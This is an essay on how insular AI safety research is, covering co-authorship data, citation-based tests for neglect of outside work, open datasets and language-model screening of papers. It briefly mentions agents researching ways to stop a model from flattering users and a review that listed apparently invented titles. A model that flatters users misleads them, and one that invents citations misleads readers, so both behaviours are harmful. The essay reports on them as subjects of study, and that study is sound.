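In *Publish or perish* (2023), Krueger recounts the reasons safety researchers gave for skipping machine learning conferences. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write conference papers, and finally that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger calls this a "stylized recounting" of a few conversations, so it can't show how common these reasons are. It also leaves out researchers at the large AI companies, whom Krueger counts as a separate community.

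Krueger suggested, in what he called a cynical view, that not publishing creates a "moat" around a researcher's work, because anyone who wants to build on it has to ask the researcher. A commenter found this implausible, since anyone can read the Alignment Forum, and thought it more likely that people either judge the downsides of publishing correctly or exaggerate them because writing up results is boring.

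Another commenter argued that for some projects, getting results into a conference would cut the amount of research done by half or more. Someone else replied that publication mostly benefits other people, so researchers who consider only what they themselves gain or lose will publish too little. The same person warned that reviewers would quickly reject some forum work for unknowingly duplicating earlier research.

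Researchers who post their work on a forum instead of submitting it for peer review give up one way of learning about earlier papers. A reviewer from another field may know of a paper that no search would have found. Someone with that knowledge might also come across a forum post, but a journal editor can look for such a reviewer.

People also defend the community's habits by saying that personal trust saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is "so much easier" to message someone he knows than to check a stranger. Together with Marius Hobbhahn's point that three months is a very long time at the frontier, this is a good defence of posting first and hiring through friends.

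Slow peer review is a better reason to avoid publishing in journals than to avoid reading them. Readers don't have to wait three months for reviewers, although an article may be old by the time it appears. They can also judge a stranger's paper by checking its assumptions, baselines and code. This takes time, so relying on familiar names is an understandable shortcut. But readers will rarely know an engineer who has written one good paper about AI, so a reader who takes the shortcut is likely to miss it.

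### A map of who works with whom

The largest quantitative study of insularity concerns the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among the 6,442 safety and ethics papers they found at twelve conferences, including only the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. In 83.1% of collaborations, both people belonged to the same field.

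Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with another safety researcher, and that the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. These percentages imply that out of every 1,000 collaborations, about 469 were within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between the two. The total within one field is therefore about 831, far more than the 506 or so expected if people had chosen their co-authors regardless of field.

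These numbers fit together only if every author in the calculation counts as either safety or ethics, but 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, just over half, had a mixed record. Leaving them out would exclude the people most likely to work across the divide. Assigning each of them to one side would mean that some collaborations counted as "within" a field involve people who work in both. Roytburg and Miller don't explain which they did, so the divide may be less sharp than 83.1% suggests.

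Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking someone in safety to someone in ethics. Their abstract instead attributes more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers, but the results give this figure for authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share was still 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, which would happen even without a divide between the fields.

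The share of researcher pairs linked by a chain of five or fewer collaborations is a better sign of separation. Such chains linked 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels. Even this evidence is mixed, because only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were linked this way.

The study cannot show that safety researchers ignore engineering. All twelve conferences it covers are core venues, and its filter excluded papers that merely apply AI to another field. It also measures co-authorship, and an alignment researcher can learn a lot from a control engineering journal without co-authoring with anyone who publishes in it.

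### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Two groups of researchers can each publish half of a useful idea without anyone connecting the halves. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a famous example in 1986. In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much. Some papers reported that these patients often had unusually thick blood and sticky platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Other papers reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky.

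Papers on fish oil and papers on Raynaud's syndrome hardly cited each other, and nobody had published the obvious suggestion that fish oil might help people with the syndrome. Swanson, who was not a doctor, made it after reading both sets of papers. He called such ideas "undiscovered public knowledge". In 1989 a small clinical trial found that fish oil helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

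Safety researchers could similarly easily miss work on the dispatch filter's weakness, which is that a series of commands can overload a line even though each one is allowed. Control engineers have long studied how to prevent this, and they use the term "recursive feasibility" for a guarantee that if a controller has an action within the limits now, it will still have one at every later step. A researcher studying language model agents might instead call the danger "harm through a series of innocent steps". A search for either phrase would miss papers that use only the other.

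Readers can follow citations between control engineering and research on language model agents only if some papers in one field cite the other, and a few do. For example, Pandya and colleagues built a filter that applies a closely related idea from control engineering to language model agents. One such paper can help a lot, because a reader can use its reference list to move from one field to the other.

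Databases can also omit citations that appear in the papers themselves. OpenAlex lacks the reference lists of many African journal articles, so anyone using it to trace citations through those journals would soon have no references to follow.

Swanson's task was easier than an alignment researcher's in one way. Both groups of doctors used the same words for blood and platelets, and these shared terms connected their work. In alignment, different fields may use different names for the same idea. Swanson's success is also an example chosen with hindsight, and many pairs of papers that look just as promising lead nowhere.

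### A citation test for neglect

Citations could provide a direct test of whether core authors neglect outside work. An analyst would take all the relevant papers that exist and find what share appeared in outside venues. The analyst would then look at the relevant papers that core authors cite and find the outside share of those:

$$\text{citation ratio} = \frac{\text{outside share of the relevant papers that core papers cite}}{\text{outside share of all relevant papers}}.$$

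A ratio of 1 means that core authors cite outside papers in proportion to how many there are. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of relevant papers are outside the core but only 6% of relevant references are to them. The ratio is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2. With 1,000 relevant papers and 1,000 references, the 300 outside papers would receive 60 references and the 700 core papers would receive 940, so the average core paper would receive almost seven times as many as the average outside one.

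Nobody seems to have published this test for alignment research. Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship partly because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence. Their concern is fair, and a ratio of 0.2 would not prove neglect without several controls.

Topic matters most. Suppose that half of the 1,000 relevant papers are about language models and half about robots, and that core authors write almost entirely about language models:

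| Topic | Relevant papers | Outside share | References from core papers | Outside share of references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 500 | 5% | 980 | 5% |
| Robots | 500 | 55% | 20 | 55% |
| Both | 1,000 | 30% | 1,000 | 6% |

The overall ratio is still 0.2, but within each topic it is exactly 1. These authors rarely cite outside venues because they cite very little about robots, not because they are biased against the venues. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether methods for robots carry over to language models, which can't be determined from the citations. Controlling for topic tests for a bias against venues but hides any neglect of a whole subject, so an analyst should report the ratio both with and without the control.

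Comparisons of citation counts should also account for the papers' ages, especially as authors in a fast-moving field prefer to cite recent work. The fairest comparison is between papers that became public in the same year, counting only citations from the next two or three years. A core paper usually becomes public when its preprint is posted. A journal article without a preprint may have become public a year or more after its authors finished the work, and that delay could explain why few people cite it.

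Quality is harder to control for. If outside papers are worse on average, citing them less is good judgement. Analysts can't use citations to measure quality, since a neglected paper will have few citations however good it is. They would need people to rate a sample of papers on criteria such as the strength of the baselines, without seeing the venue, authors or citation counts. Some raters should be engineers, or the ratings might only measure how much a paper resembles a machine learning paper.

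An analyst should also remove self-citations, which raise the core share without showing a preference for anyone else's work. A comparison with another field would help, because researchers in every field mostly cite work close to their own. If computer vision papers also had a ratio of 0.2 for relevant work in engineering journals, AI safety would be no more insular than ordinary computer science.

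An incomplete search can make outside research look less neglected than it is. Suppose the search in the first example missed half of the 300 outside papers, all of them with unfamiliar wording and uncited by core authors. The apparent outside share would fall from 30% to about 18%, the references would stay the same, and the ratio would rise from 0.2 to 0.34. Analysts are more likely to miss the papers that the community has overlooked most.

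### Open labels and datasets

Some of the data for such a test are already free. ETO publishes labels, updated monthly, that show whether its classifiers marked each work in OpenAlex as relevant to AI, robotics, AI safety and several other subjects. An analyst can match these labels to each work's venue and reference list in OpenAlex to get a rough first ratio without collecting new papers.

ETO's safety labels can miss relevant engineering papers because, as in its published counts, ETO tests only AI papers for safety. A blank label therefore doesn't mean that a paper is irrelevant. Another release, from CSET, has safety labels for English-language works after 2009 that its classifiers placed in AI, computer vision, robotics or language processing. A robotics paper can therefore have a safety label there without being classified as AI, but a paper on controlling a chemical reactor might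 still fall outside all four fields. Reading a few hundred papers with blank labels from control journals could help estimate how much relevant work is missing.

A second resource, matthewkenney's *S2ORC Safety*, contains 16,806 papers from a large collection of computer science research. A program grouped similar papers, and a small language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged the groups and then individual papers. A further pass rechecked suspicious exclusions. The records include full text, references and venues, along with details such as the kind of harm, the threat considered and the baselines used. Someone could search them for every paper that tests a safeguard on an agent, whatever term the paper uses for it.

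The dataset's maker describes the labels as useful annotations and "not ground truth". A bigger limitation for finding outside work is that the collection started from computer science, so it probably omits much of control and power engineering. It would be more useful for finding applied papers by computer scientists and tracing which engineering papers they cite.

### Language models as screeners

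Language models make it practical to screen whole journals instead of searching them for keywords, which can match many unrelated papers. In tests by Roytburg and Miller, keywords found 68 of 75 known safety papers but also accepted 31 of 75 unrelated ones. They then had a language model check each paper that matched, and compared 120 of its decisions with those of two people. The model agreed with one person on 109 and with the other on 113, while the two people agreed with each other on 111, so on this task the model was about as consistent as a human reader.

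But all of those papers came from core conferences, and the model may do worse on engineering abstracts. Roytburg and Miller also told the model to reject papers that merely apply AI to another field, so it might well have rejected the dispatch paper. A better instruction for finding outside work would be to ask whether a method or finding could help make an AI system do what people intend, regardless of whether the authors mention safety.

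*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the yearly review, used a language model to filter links. The review team found "systematic omissions", so they went through the filtered links by hand. After publication, a reader from AE Studio, an AI company, reported that the review listed three of the company's outputs with correct links but nonexistent titles, and cited a critique that appeared to be invented. The reader suspected that a language model was responsible. The review team replied that they had written the text themselves and used language models only for specific tasks. Whatever the cause, a program that copies titles directly from a database record would avoid this kind of error.

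Screening also leaves people with a lot to read. If 1% of 100,000 engineering papers were relevant, and a model found 90% of those while wrongly accepting 2% of the others, it would pass on 900 relevant papers and 1,980 irrelevant ones. At ten minutes each, sorting them would take one person 480 hours, or twelve working weeks. That is far too much work for a researcher looking for ideas in their spare time, but a funder could pay for it at modest cost, so it makes sense for one group to sort the papers once and publish the list.

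A new journal could help explain why a paper matters. *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026) announces plans to pay reviewers and publish their short guide to each accepted paper, covering its intended readers, contribution and caveats. Such a guide would be very useful for a proof from control theory, though the journal would publish guides only for its own papers. It plans to start with foundational research, including formal safety proofs, which might attract some control theorists. One commenter warned that the announcement sounded as if it was written for LessWrong readers and might put off other academics, and the editors agreed to use more conventional language.

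AI agents may soon do much of the reading. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a team of five agents looked for ways to stop a model from flattering its users. They achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement with a literature review and 20.7% without one. In a separate comparison, they scored 23.3% when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they could not. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two baseline scores, 29.4% and 23.3%, differ by about six points, so luck could explain much of either drop. The experiment also did not test whether a paper from an engineering journal would have helped the agents more than another preprint.
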